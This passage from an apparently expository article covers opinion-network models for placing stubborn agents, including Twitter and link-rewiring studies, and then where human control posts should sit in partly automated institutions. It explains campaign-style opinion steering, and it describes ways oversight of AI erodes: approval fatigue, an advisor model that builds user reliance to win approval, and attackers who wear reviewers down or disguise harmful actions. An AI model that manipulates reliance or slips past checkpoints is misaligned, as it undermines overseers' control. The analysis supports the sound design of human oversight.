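Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63 percent of the possible increase in the mean. Boyd and colleagues also prove that getting arbitrarily close to the best mean is NP-hard. They take a network in which everyone has three neighbours and link each person to one opponent. If the chosen agents include at least one end of every original link, each remaining person is linked to three agents and one opponent, so their opinion is 3/4. If two linked people are both not agents, each has an opinion of at most 11/16, because a walk from one can also reach an opponent through the other. A sufficiently accurate method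 could therefore distinguish networks in which some k people touch every link from networks in which any k people miss a fixed share of the links. Distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard.

### Five people in a line

Suppose five people stand in a line and each listens to their immediate neighbours. Person 1 is an opponent who holds opinion 0, and the campaign can place one agent, who holds opinion 1. Opinions rise in equal steps from the opponent to the agent, as in an example in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues, 2013). Everyone beyond the agent adopts opinion 1.

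| Agent placed at | Opinions of persons 1 to 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |
| Person 3 | 0, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 |
| Person 4 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| Person 5 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 0.5 |

The best place for an agent is next to the opponent, because an agent there cuts the opponent off from everyone else. The table also shows diminishing returns. Adding an agent at person 3 raises the sum of the opinions by 3.5 if there are no other agents, by 1 if there is already one at person 5, and by nothing if there is already one at person 2.

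With opponents at both ends of the line, the sum is 2 wherever the agent is placed. If person 3 also had a friend outside the line, person 3 would become the best choice, with a sum of 3. Vassio and colleagues prove a more general result for networks without loops, with links of equal strength and at least two opponents, all at the ends of branches. In these networks, the best single agent lies on a path between two opponents, at a branching point if any such path has one.

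In networks with loops, the best position also tends to be near the opponent. When Boyd and colleagues put an opponent at the centre of an 11-by-11 grid, the best reply was one of the four adjacent positions. In a network of two grids joined by a single link, the campaign had to weigh closeness to the opponent against closeness to that link.

A campaign can also divide a fixed amount of persuasion among everyone instead of choosing particular people to target. The mean opinion is then strictly concave in the shares, so the best division is unique. If the persuasion is very strong, the best division concentrates around the opponent.

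A real opponent could respond by placing more agents. In a ring where each person listens only to the next, the side that moves second can choose the person who listens directly to the first side's agent. Every walk then reaches the second side's agent first, so the first side wins only its own agent.

### How the goal differs from the Gramian measures

The same line shows how much this goal differs from steering capacity. Suppose person 1's opinion stays at 0 and every other person's opinion x_i changes at the rate dx_i/dt = Σ_j (x_j − x_i), where the sum is over person i's neighbours. An actuator now pushes one person's opinion up or down while that person still listens to neighbours.

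| Person | Mean opinion with a stubborn agent there | Trace measure with an actuator there | Log-determinant measure with an actuator there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −16.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | −16.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −∞ |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | −16.4 |

The trace measure reverses the campaign's ranking. It ranks person 5 highest because the effect of an input fades most slowly far from the person whose opinion is fixed. The log determinant ranks persons 2, 3 and 5 equally and rules out person 4, because an input there cannot affect x₂ + x₃ − x₅, which decays at its own rate.

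The campaign cares about a single number at equilibrium, but the Gramian accounts for every pattern of opinions that an input can produce, including those of no use to the campaign, such as raising person 2 while lowering person 5. It also measures movement away from the resting point, wherever that is. If person 1 held opinion 1 instead of 0, the Gramian would be the same, but a new agent would achieve nothing because everyone would already agree with the campaign. The Gramian also does not account for an opponent who responds.

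A stubborn agent also takes up one place in the campaign's budget however long it holds its opinion, whereas a constant push that lasts forever would use unlimited control energy. A designer who wants one lasting outcome against known opponents should therefore optimize that outcome directly. The Gramian is more useful when the targets may change.

### Twitter networks

In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Hunter and Zaman (2018) adapt the model to social media. Users post at different rates, a post may not express its author's exact opinion, and followers respond less to new posts as they become more set in their views. Hunter and Zaman prove that the expected opinions still converge to a weighted mean of the stubborn users' opinions, provided that followers' responses do not shrink too quickly. Shrinking in proportion to 1/t is slow enough. The equilibrium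 depends on who follows whom, how often users post and who is stubborn, but not on how fast the others become set in their views.

In Hunter and Zaman's model, a campaign adds one new account with opinion 1 and chooses which users will follow it. Whenever a random walk visits one of these users, it has some chance of ending at the new account, so the mean opinion is again a submodular function of the set of users chosen. They prove this with matrix algebra.

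A later version of the paper tests the method on two Twitter networks, one of 104,755 users who discussed Brexit and one of 40,456 users who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. A neural network estimated each user's opinion from their tweets, and Hunter and Zaman treated users with average scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn. The new account posted at the average rate so it would not look like spam.

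The model predicts that, with 100 greedily chosen followers, the account would move 1,197 users past an opinion of 0.5 in the Brexit network and 403 in the Gilets Jaunes network, or about 1.5 and 1 percent of the users who were not stubborn. Hunter and Zaman suspect that starting opinions explain the difference, since only 7.4 percent of the non-stubborn users in the Brexit network were already above 0.5, compared with 73.7 percent in the Gilets Jaunes network. In their plot, the effect on the mean opinion grows quickly over roughly the first hundred followers and more slowly after that.

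Greedy selection raised the average opinion more than three simpler rules did. Choosing the users who posted most did worst, and choosing those with the most followers did better. The best simple rule ranked each user by how much the average opinion would change if that user became stubborn and switched from 0 to 1. In the Gilets Jaunes network, this rule eventually matched greedy selection when the goal was to move people's opinions past 0.5.

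The greedy search considered only the 1,000 users who ranked highest by that rule, because checking everyone would have taken too long. The guarantee therefore compares the result only with the best choice among those 1,000. Nobody ran the campaign, so the shifts are calculated from the model, which assumes that each chosen user would follow the new account and respond to it as they would to any other account. The neural network classified 86 percent of the test tweets correctly for Brexit and 83 percent for the Gilets Jaunes, so the opinion scores also contain errors.

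### Winning a majority by adding links

The diminishing returns are lost when the goal is to maximize the number of people whose opinions exceed a threshold. Suppose P listens to an opponent and to two others, A and B, who listen only to that opponent. Making A an agent raises P's opinion from 0 to 1/3, and making B an agent as well raises it to 2/3. Adding B first therefore puts only B above a threshold of 0.5, but adding B after A puts both B and P above it. So Hunter and Zaman give no guarantee for their threshold goal.

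The median has the same difficulty, because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when a majority does (with an odd number of people). Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, try to move the median by adding follow links, as a platform could do through its recommendations. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which everyone is partially stubborn:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − λ_i)s_i + λ_i × (average opinion of those whom i follows)

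This is the earlier update rule with λ_i = d_i/(d_i + K_i). A new link exposes a user to a new opinion and dilutes the influence of everyone that user already follows.

Biondi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of added links can bring the median opinion to a threshold, even if every initial opinion is 0 or 1 and everyone is equally open to influence. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing k people so that every link involves at least one of them, which also underlies the hardness result for the mean. Greedy selection still has its guarantee for the mean, but the several practical methods they propose for the median have none. Some of these methods optimize a smooth approximation of the median, while others prioritize users near the threshold and link them to people with more favourable opinions.

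On three real networks, with λ_i = 0.8 for everyone, at least one method moved the median across 0.5.

| Network | Users | Existing links | Links added, as a share of existing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 17,938 | 5% |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,184 | about 11% |
| Twitter | 548 | 7,276 | 27% |

Even the smallest of these changes is about 900 links, or more than one per user, and the calculation assumes that users accept every suggested link. Success also depended on who was open to influence. When the most central Twitter users were also the most open, no method reached the target within the tested budget. Users who already held the favourable view tended to be central, so their openness made them less able to keep it.

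Biondi and colleagues also tried acting directly on people, making favourable users fully stubborn and others as open to influence as possible. Changing a given share of the people often moved the median further than adding the same share of links. On the political blogs, however, none of the tested methods for changing people succeeded, probably because the blogs cluster by ideology and only new links connect the clusters. If changing a person costs as much as adding one or two links per follower, acting on people costs less on Reddit and Twitter. At ten links per follower, adding links costs less on all three networks.

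### Groups of language-model agents

Researchers have also tested opinion models on groups of language-model agents that exchange messages before settling on an answer. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches how such agents change their views, across several families of language models and a range of tasks. The agents communicated either through one central agent or all with one another, and usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. Abedini and colleagues found this behaviour in standard agents, whereas researchers in other studies had designed the prompts or settings to produce it.

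Abedini and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yazici and co-authors in which the simpler DeGroot model, where agents average opinions without any lasting attachment to their initial view, did not fit accurately. This suggests that attachment to an initial view matters for these agents. But Abedini and colleagues' version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model has separate parameters for an agent's attachment to its initial view, its attachment to its latest view and its trust in each neighbour. Extra parameters improve almost any fit, so predicting one group's behaviour from values estimated in another would be a stronger test. Abedini and colleagues also caution that fixed, symmetric weights leave out the advantage that a wordy or rhetorically skilled agent may have.

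Where the model holds, the random-walk argument also applies to these groups. An agent's attachment to its initial view gives the walk an extra place to stop, while its attachment to its latest view only makes the walk pause. The group's mean opinion is therefore submodular in the set of agents made fully stubborn in favour of one answer. The guarantee no longer applies if the group decides by majority vote.

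## 2025 to 2026: where people should hold control in a partly automated institution

An institution is also a network that people steer from a few positions. In a benefits agency, some people write the rules, some review individual cases, and some deal with the results. As automated systems take over more of the work in between, it becomes less clear which of these positions still lets a person change what the agency does. A position that lets a person do this is a *human-held actuator*, or post for short. The Gramian can be used to compare posts if people and automated systems behave enough like the linear model.

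### The gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, all three serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour depends on their cooperation, and would have less reason to represent them if it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

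Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which states, markets and cultures might keep one another in check can also spread the problem. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence policy, and a state that supports those workers gains power over them.

This argument is about incentives and does not measure how much influence people have lost so far. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for measuring things such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. They also ask at what point a loss of influence becomes critical.

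Most of these measures count how much AI systems do, not how much people can still change. Someone who sets the threshold for a thousand cases may have far more influence than someone who decides one of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines individuals' control more directly by analysing real conversations with AI assistants. It finds, for example, users who appear to carry out AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for such disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. These results do not show who can still steer an institution.

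*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a scoring protocol for deciding which roles should stay human. One of its scores reflects the trust an organization would lose by automating a role. An adviser in a bank or shop branch, whom customers expect to meet in person, scores 0.90, above the threshold of 0.70, so the protocol keeps the human and adds AI assistance. The score depends on features of the role itself, such as its visibility and its effect on staff morale, and does not include what the Gramian measures, which is how far the effects of a decision made in that role spread through the organization.

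### Gramians for real organizations

No published study appears to have computed a Gramian from the measured dynamics of a real institution. The closest is *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, whose data include a real network of Norwegian companies linked through shared directors, but it assumes the dynamics. The model uses each company's links to set the rate at which its state decays, and nobody measured how one company's decisions affect another's.

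With an input at every company, the energy needed for even the hardest direction stayed bounded. The paper predicts that with one driver node, a network's worst-case energy grows exponentially with its size. For N nodes and N_D drivers, it grows roughly like e^(N/N_D), and the paper's tests on several real networks support this. Doubling the number of drivers therefore reduces the energy to roughly its square root, for example from 10¹² to 10⁶. If institutions behave this way, the first few additional posts would greatly reduce the energy needed for control.

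Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017), in *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks*, also used the wiring of real networks, including social ones, but drew the link strengths and decay rates at random. They found that the worst-case energy falls exponentially as the number of target nodes falls. In their three-node example, setting all three states takes 382 units of energy and setting only one takes 66. An institution's overseers may need far less effort if they care about a few outcomes rather than every internal detail.

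Other studies of organizations count driver nodes instead of computing energy. *Controllability Analyses on Firm Networks Based on Comprehensive Data* (2016) does this for a network of firms and compares industries. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) uses a different model, in which the links carry the changing states, and finds that driver nodes tend to be hubs, whereas in the model of Liu and colleagues they tend not to be. So even whether to put people at the hubs depends on how the institution passes on decisions, not only on its wiring diagram.

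### A three-state institution

A small model shows what such measurements could reveal. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x₁ describe an agency's rules, x₂ its automated case decisions and x₃ the outcomes for the public, each as a deviation from its usual level. Rules feed decisions with strength c, decisions feed outcomes with strength 2, and every deviation decays at rate 1:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁
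dx₂/dt = c x₁ − x₂ + u₂
dx₃/dt = 2x₂ − x₃ + u₃

The agency can place one person. A rule-setter supplies u₁, a case reviewer supplies u₂, and an outcome office, which might pay compensation directly, supplies u₃.

Suppose that only outcomes matter. The relevant number is then the entry of W in row 3, column 3, which is the squared response of outcomes to a unit kick, added up over time. In the terms of *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, it is the output Gramian for a single target. A kick to the rules makes outcomes follow the path c t² e^(−t), since the effect has to build up through two links. The score is

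c² ∫ t⁴ e^(−2t) dt = c² × 24/32 = 0.75c²

The same calculation for the other posts gives the following scores.

| Post | Response of outcomes to a unit kick | Score when c = 2 | Score when c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | c t² e^(−t) | 3 | 0.03 |
| Case reviewer | 2t e^(−t) | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome office | e^(−t) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The least control energy needed to raise outcomes by one unit is one divided by the score, if the other states can take any final values. When c = 2, the rule-setter needs a third of a unit of energy, the reviewer needs 1 and the outcome office needs 2. When c = 0.2, the rule-setter needs 33.

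A fall in c means that the automated system responds less to the written rules, perhaps because it relies more on patterns in past cases. The rule-setter's formal powers do not change, but a tenfold drop in c cuts the score for that post a hundredfold. The reviewer's post scores higher than the rule-setter's once c falls below about 1.15, and the outcome office does too below about 0.82. The crossing point does not change much if we consider constant pushes instead of kicks. A constant push of one unit eventually shifts outcomes by 2c when applied to the rules, 2 when applied to the decisions and 1 when applied at the outcome office, so the reviewer and rule-setter have equal effect at c = 1, and the reviewer has more below that.

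This is a small version of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it can happen without anyone seizing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining it.

With two people to place, a pair's outcome score is the sum of the scores for its two posts. The best pair is the rule-setter and the reviewer when c = 2, and the reviewer and the outcome office when c = 0.2, but the second pair leaves nobody able to change the rules. Finding the fewest posts that bring the institution to one exact state would be much harder, as it was for general networks.

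The log-determinant measure gives a different result because it depends on independent control of all three states. The links run one way, so a reviewer cannot affect the rules, and the outcome office can affect only outcomes. Either post alone therefore has a determinant of zero. The rule-setter can affect every state and has a determinant of c⁴/128, so that post must be filled first, whatever the value of c. The next table shows the factor by which adding a second person would multiply this determinant.

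| Post added to the rule-setter | Factor | When c = 2 | When c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | 1 + 12/c² + 16/c⁴ | 5 | about 10,300 |
| Outcome office | 1 + 4/c² | 2 | 101 |

The factor is 10,300 because the rule-setter alone has difficulty setting decisions and outcomes independently when c is small. The example also shows diminishing returns, since with c = 0.2, adding the outcome office multiplies the determinant by 101 if only the rule-setter is in place, but by slightly less than 2 if the reviewer is already there as well.

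An agency that expects its rules to stay sensible can choose which posts people hold based on outcomes. If it may need to change the rules themselves, it should keep a human rule-setter, even when that post scores badly on outcomes, and add a human reviewer as soon as it can. It could also divide authority among the posts, using each post's controllability score as its share.

### When automation pushes back

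The automated system may also resist human pushes, much like an opposing stubborn agent in an opinion network, rather than passing them on strongly or weakly as it has so far. Suppose the software monitors case decisions and pulls them back toward their usual level with strength 4, so that a deviation in x₂ decays at rate 5 instead of 1. The reviewer's direct effect on decisions (the entry of W in row 2, column 2) falls from 1/2 to 1/10. The effect on outcomes falls proportionally more, from 1 to 0.07, because each correction has less time to reach the public before the software undoes it.

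Whether this weakens everyone depends on what the software compares decisions with. If it pulls them toward the level that the current rules imply, the equation becomes

dx₂/dt = 5(c x₁ − x₂) + u₂

A lasting change in the rules eventually has the same effect as in the original model, but decisions follow it faster. The outcome scores for c = 2 are as follows.

| Automated correction | Rule-setter | Case reviewer | Outcome office |
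|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toward the usual level | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Toward what the rules imply | 3.9 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

Correcting the monitored decisions toward their usual level weakens the reviewer and makes the outcome office the best post for a person to hold, since it is the only one whose effect does not pass through those decisions. Correcting them toward the rules also weakens the reviewer, but it makes the rule-setter stronger than before.

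The reviewer could regain influence by setting the target level toward which the software corrects. Moving that target by one unit pushes decisions with strength 4. If changing the target takes no more effort than changing decisions did, this brings the reviewer's outcome score back to 1.07. This fits Chin and colleagues' proposed definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The Gramian measures how easily someone at a post can achieve a goal, but it doesn't capture whose goal the automated system is pursuing unless the modeller includes the target as an input.

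Gramians still add if the correction works the same way whoever is appointed, but not if an appointment changes the correction, and with it the matrix A. Suppose a reviewer is allowed to switch the correction off. Adding a rule-setter then raises the outcome score by 0.16 if there is no reviewer and by 3 if there is one. Returns no longer diminish, so the 63 percent guarantee does not apply.

### Skills that fade and advice that steers

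The guarantee for greedy selection requires each post to contribute the same matrix to W regardless of who holds the other posts. That assumption is reasonable for a heater, but for people it is a testable claim.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. People also tend to accept automated suggestions that are wrong, and they agree with an AI system's answer more often if they see it before forming their own. Over time, they also lose practice at the task. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she wrote that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

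The position paper draws on studies of many kinds of automation, and some of its evidence on AI agents is early results or users' own reports. It makes a good case that skills decline but gives no rate for an institution's overseers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that capacity shrinks by 9 percent a year from disuse. The studies behind this figure report very different rates. In one, cognitive skill fell by 10 to 20 percent a month, and in another, institutional memory fell by 8 to 12 percent a year.

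Even a modest rate of weakening matters, because a post's score depends on the square of its strength. If the reviewer's push weakens by 9 percent a year, the reviewer's outcome score in the three-state model falls from 1 to below 0.5 in less than four years. The outcome office is then the better post, if its own strength has held up. The same paper tests rates from 2 to 15 percent a year. The switch comes after 17 years at the lowest rate and two years at the highest, so an agency that chose its posts only once could end up with the wrong ones.

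If a person's strength declines at a fixed rate, the designer can integrate each post's weakening input over a chosen horizon, and the resulting Gramians still add. But if a person needs practice to stay skilled, strength depends on how often that person has intervened. The input then appears twice in the equations, directly and through the skill it maintains, and the model is no longer linear. A reviewer can also lose practice because a colleague upstream resolves all the difficult cases. Halving the reviewer's strength would cut that post's contribution to a quarter, so adding the colleague might lower the total. Greedy selection has no guarantee when adding people can lower the score.

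Advice can weaken a post even when the person's skills are intact. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an advisor that can only talk to someone who acts. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from round to round:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the person ends up following the advice a third of the time. If this person holds the reviewer's post and only two thirds of the push reflects their own judgement, the post's outcome score as a human-held actuator is about 0.44 instead of 1, and the advisor has gained an actuator in the same place.

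Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor says. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could do, more reliance on the advisor never increases this guarantee. An advisor rewarded by the person's approval in each round has a reason to build reliance, but only when the relationship lasts long enough for the approval gained later to outweigh the approval lost early on. In the paper's worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A test of the advisor's influence on the day of deployment would not detect this difference. An outside cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

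The model covers only people obeying advice, not people using it to make a better plan of their own, so it may overstate the loss for an expert who treats the software as one source among several. The main difficulty for the Gramian is that past messages determine ε, which multiplies the person's input, so the sum over posts is valid only while reliance stays roughly constant.

### Power without knowledge

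*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a stricter test, by Sterz and co-authors, of whether an overseer can do the job. The test has four requirements, and the Gramian covers only the first, the power to intervene. The overseer also needs enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the work properly.

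The *observability Gramian*, the counterpart of the controllability Gramian, measures how precisely someone can infer a system's state from noisy readings at certain points. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* points out that in a network whose links work equally well both ways, the direction in state space that is hardest to control from a set of nodes is also the hardest to observe from them.

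In the three-state institution, influence runs one way, from rules to decisions to outcomes. The rule-setter can move every state but learns nothing about decisions or outcomes by reading only the rules. The outcome office can change only outcomes, but tracking them over time gives it information about all three states. Good placement therefore includes sending information back up the chain. Chin and colleagues likewise describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that breaks if any part fails.

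Because of this dependence, some posts are valuable only in combination with others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, describes oversight divided among an operator who watches individual outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study the system over time, and a compliance officer who monitors what operators and developers tell each other. The compliance officer may never be directly involved in a decision but can determine whether anyone else acts in time.

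This can make greedy selection perform badly, as a variation on the three-state model shows. Let c = 0.2 and suppose there is no outcome office. A reviewer who can override decisions but cannot see which ones are wrong scores 0 alone, as does an analyst who finds the errors but cannot change anything. Together they score 1. An agency that fills two places greedily takes the rule-setter first, for a score of 0.03. No other single post then adds anything, so the agency ends up with 3 percent of the best pair's score. This departure from the linear model is probably the most common of those considered here, because real organizations routinely separate the people who know from the people who decide. A designer can avoid the problem by treating the reviewer and the analyst as one candidate that uses two places, although plain greedy selection then needs adjusting because candidates use different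 numbers of places.

In four workshops, Faas and colleagues also observed specialists in psychology and computer science who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing their effort, for example on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The study is small and concerns how the work felt more than how many errors people caught, but it suggests that motivation depends on how an institution divides the checking.

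### Learning where to check

To concentrate effort, an institution must know where its automated system is unreliable, and it usually finds that out only by checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies this problem for a firm that uses AI predictions on many tasks and can collect only a limited number of human answers, or labels, to correct them.

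Each task has a difficulty A, the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction. With n labels, the expected squared error is about A/n. An extra label therefore helps less and less, and at the best allocation the last unit of money must reduce the weighted error equally on every task. If w is a task's importance and h is the cost of a label, this gives

n proportional to √(wA/h)

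For example, with two equally important tasks of difficulty 0.04 and 0.01 and a budget of 30 labels, the rule assigns 20 labels to the harder task and 10 to the easier one. The total error is 0.0030, compared with 0.0033 for an equal split.

The firm does not know in advance how difficult each task is. Ye and colleagues' method estimates the difficulties from the same labels that correct the predictions, and gives each new label to the task with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit per unit of cost. In a synthetic test with 2,000 labels, its error measure was 3.4 percent higher than if the difficulties had been known, compared with 36.4 percent higher for equal allocation. It matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7 percent fewer labels in the synthetic tests, but only up to 4.5 percent fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. The saving on the survey was small partly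 because the number of labels a question justifies grows with the square root of its difficulty, so the hardest question, which was ten times as difficult as the easiest, justified only about three times as many labels.

Even when reliability is unknown, the total error is the sum of the errors on each task. Each extra label on a task also helps less than the one before, so greedy allocation would be exactly optimal if the firm knew the difficulties and every label cost the same. Having to learn the difficulties makes the allocation worse, but Ye and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

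The method would have a more serious problem with the overseers whom Mitchell and colleagues describe. It treats human answers as the truth, apart from noise. When overseers have started to copy the AI system, the system's predictions explain their answers almost perfectly. The task then looks easy, so the rule assigns it fewer checks, even though checking has stopped working there. This was not a concern in the survey, because respondents answered for themselves. An agency that audits automated decisions could reduce the risk by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

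### Defined intervention points

Many AI agents ask their users for permission as they work, but as agents carry out longer chains of actions, nobody can think carefully about each request. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take more than eight hours. If only 20 of the actions need a person, the same time allows 25 minutes for each. This is a practical reason for institutions to define intervention points in advance, based on how risky, sensitive or hard to reverse an action is.

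Singapore's government, in its framework for agents, asks organizations to define such checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI similarly designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks.

In an actuator schedule, each checkpoint is a post at a particular time, and the institution chooses a few of these pairs under a limit on attention. Chin and colleagues list bad timing and ineffective placement among the ways intervention fails. The three-state model gives an example of bad placement. A checkpoint on individual decisions achieves little if the software corrects them afterwards, while a checkpoint on changes to the software's target can be worth as much as the reviewer's original post.

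Setting limits in advance does not guarantee that people feel in control. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, some developers listed forbidden actions before starting, such as deleting certain files. Others relied on the default settings. Several still felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

Approval requests need not become meaningless, however. Anthropic's measurements of its agents in use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be saving their attention for the moments that need it, although the pattern does not show that they interrupt at the right moments. Attackers could also try to exploit a checkpoint by wearing reviewers down with requests or by describing a harmful action in a harmless-looking summary.

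Many proposals would relax the checkpoints as an agent proves reliable. This saves effort, but it also takes away the practice that keeps reviewers capable, so they would be least practiced when the institution depended on them most. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue and keeping up their skills in the underlying work. An institution could also keep some checkpoints it no longer needs for catching errors, so that reviewers stay in practice, though this would slow the work by a known amount.

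Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people lose by following such rules, the stronger their incentive to get around them. If they are right, a post from which someone can change outcomes with little effort and few interruptions has a better chance of surviving than one that slows down every case.
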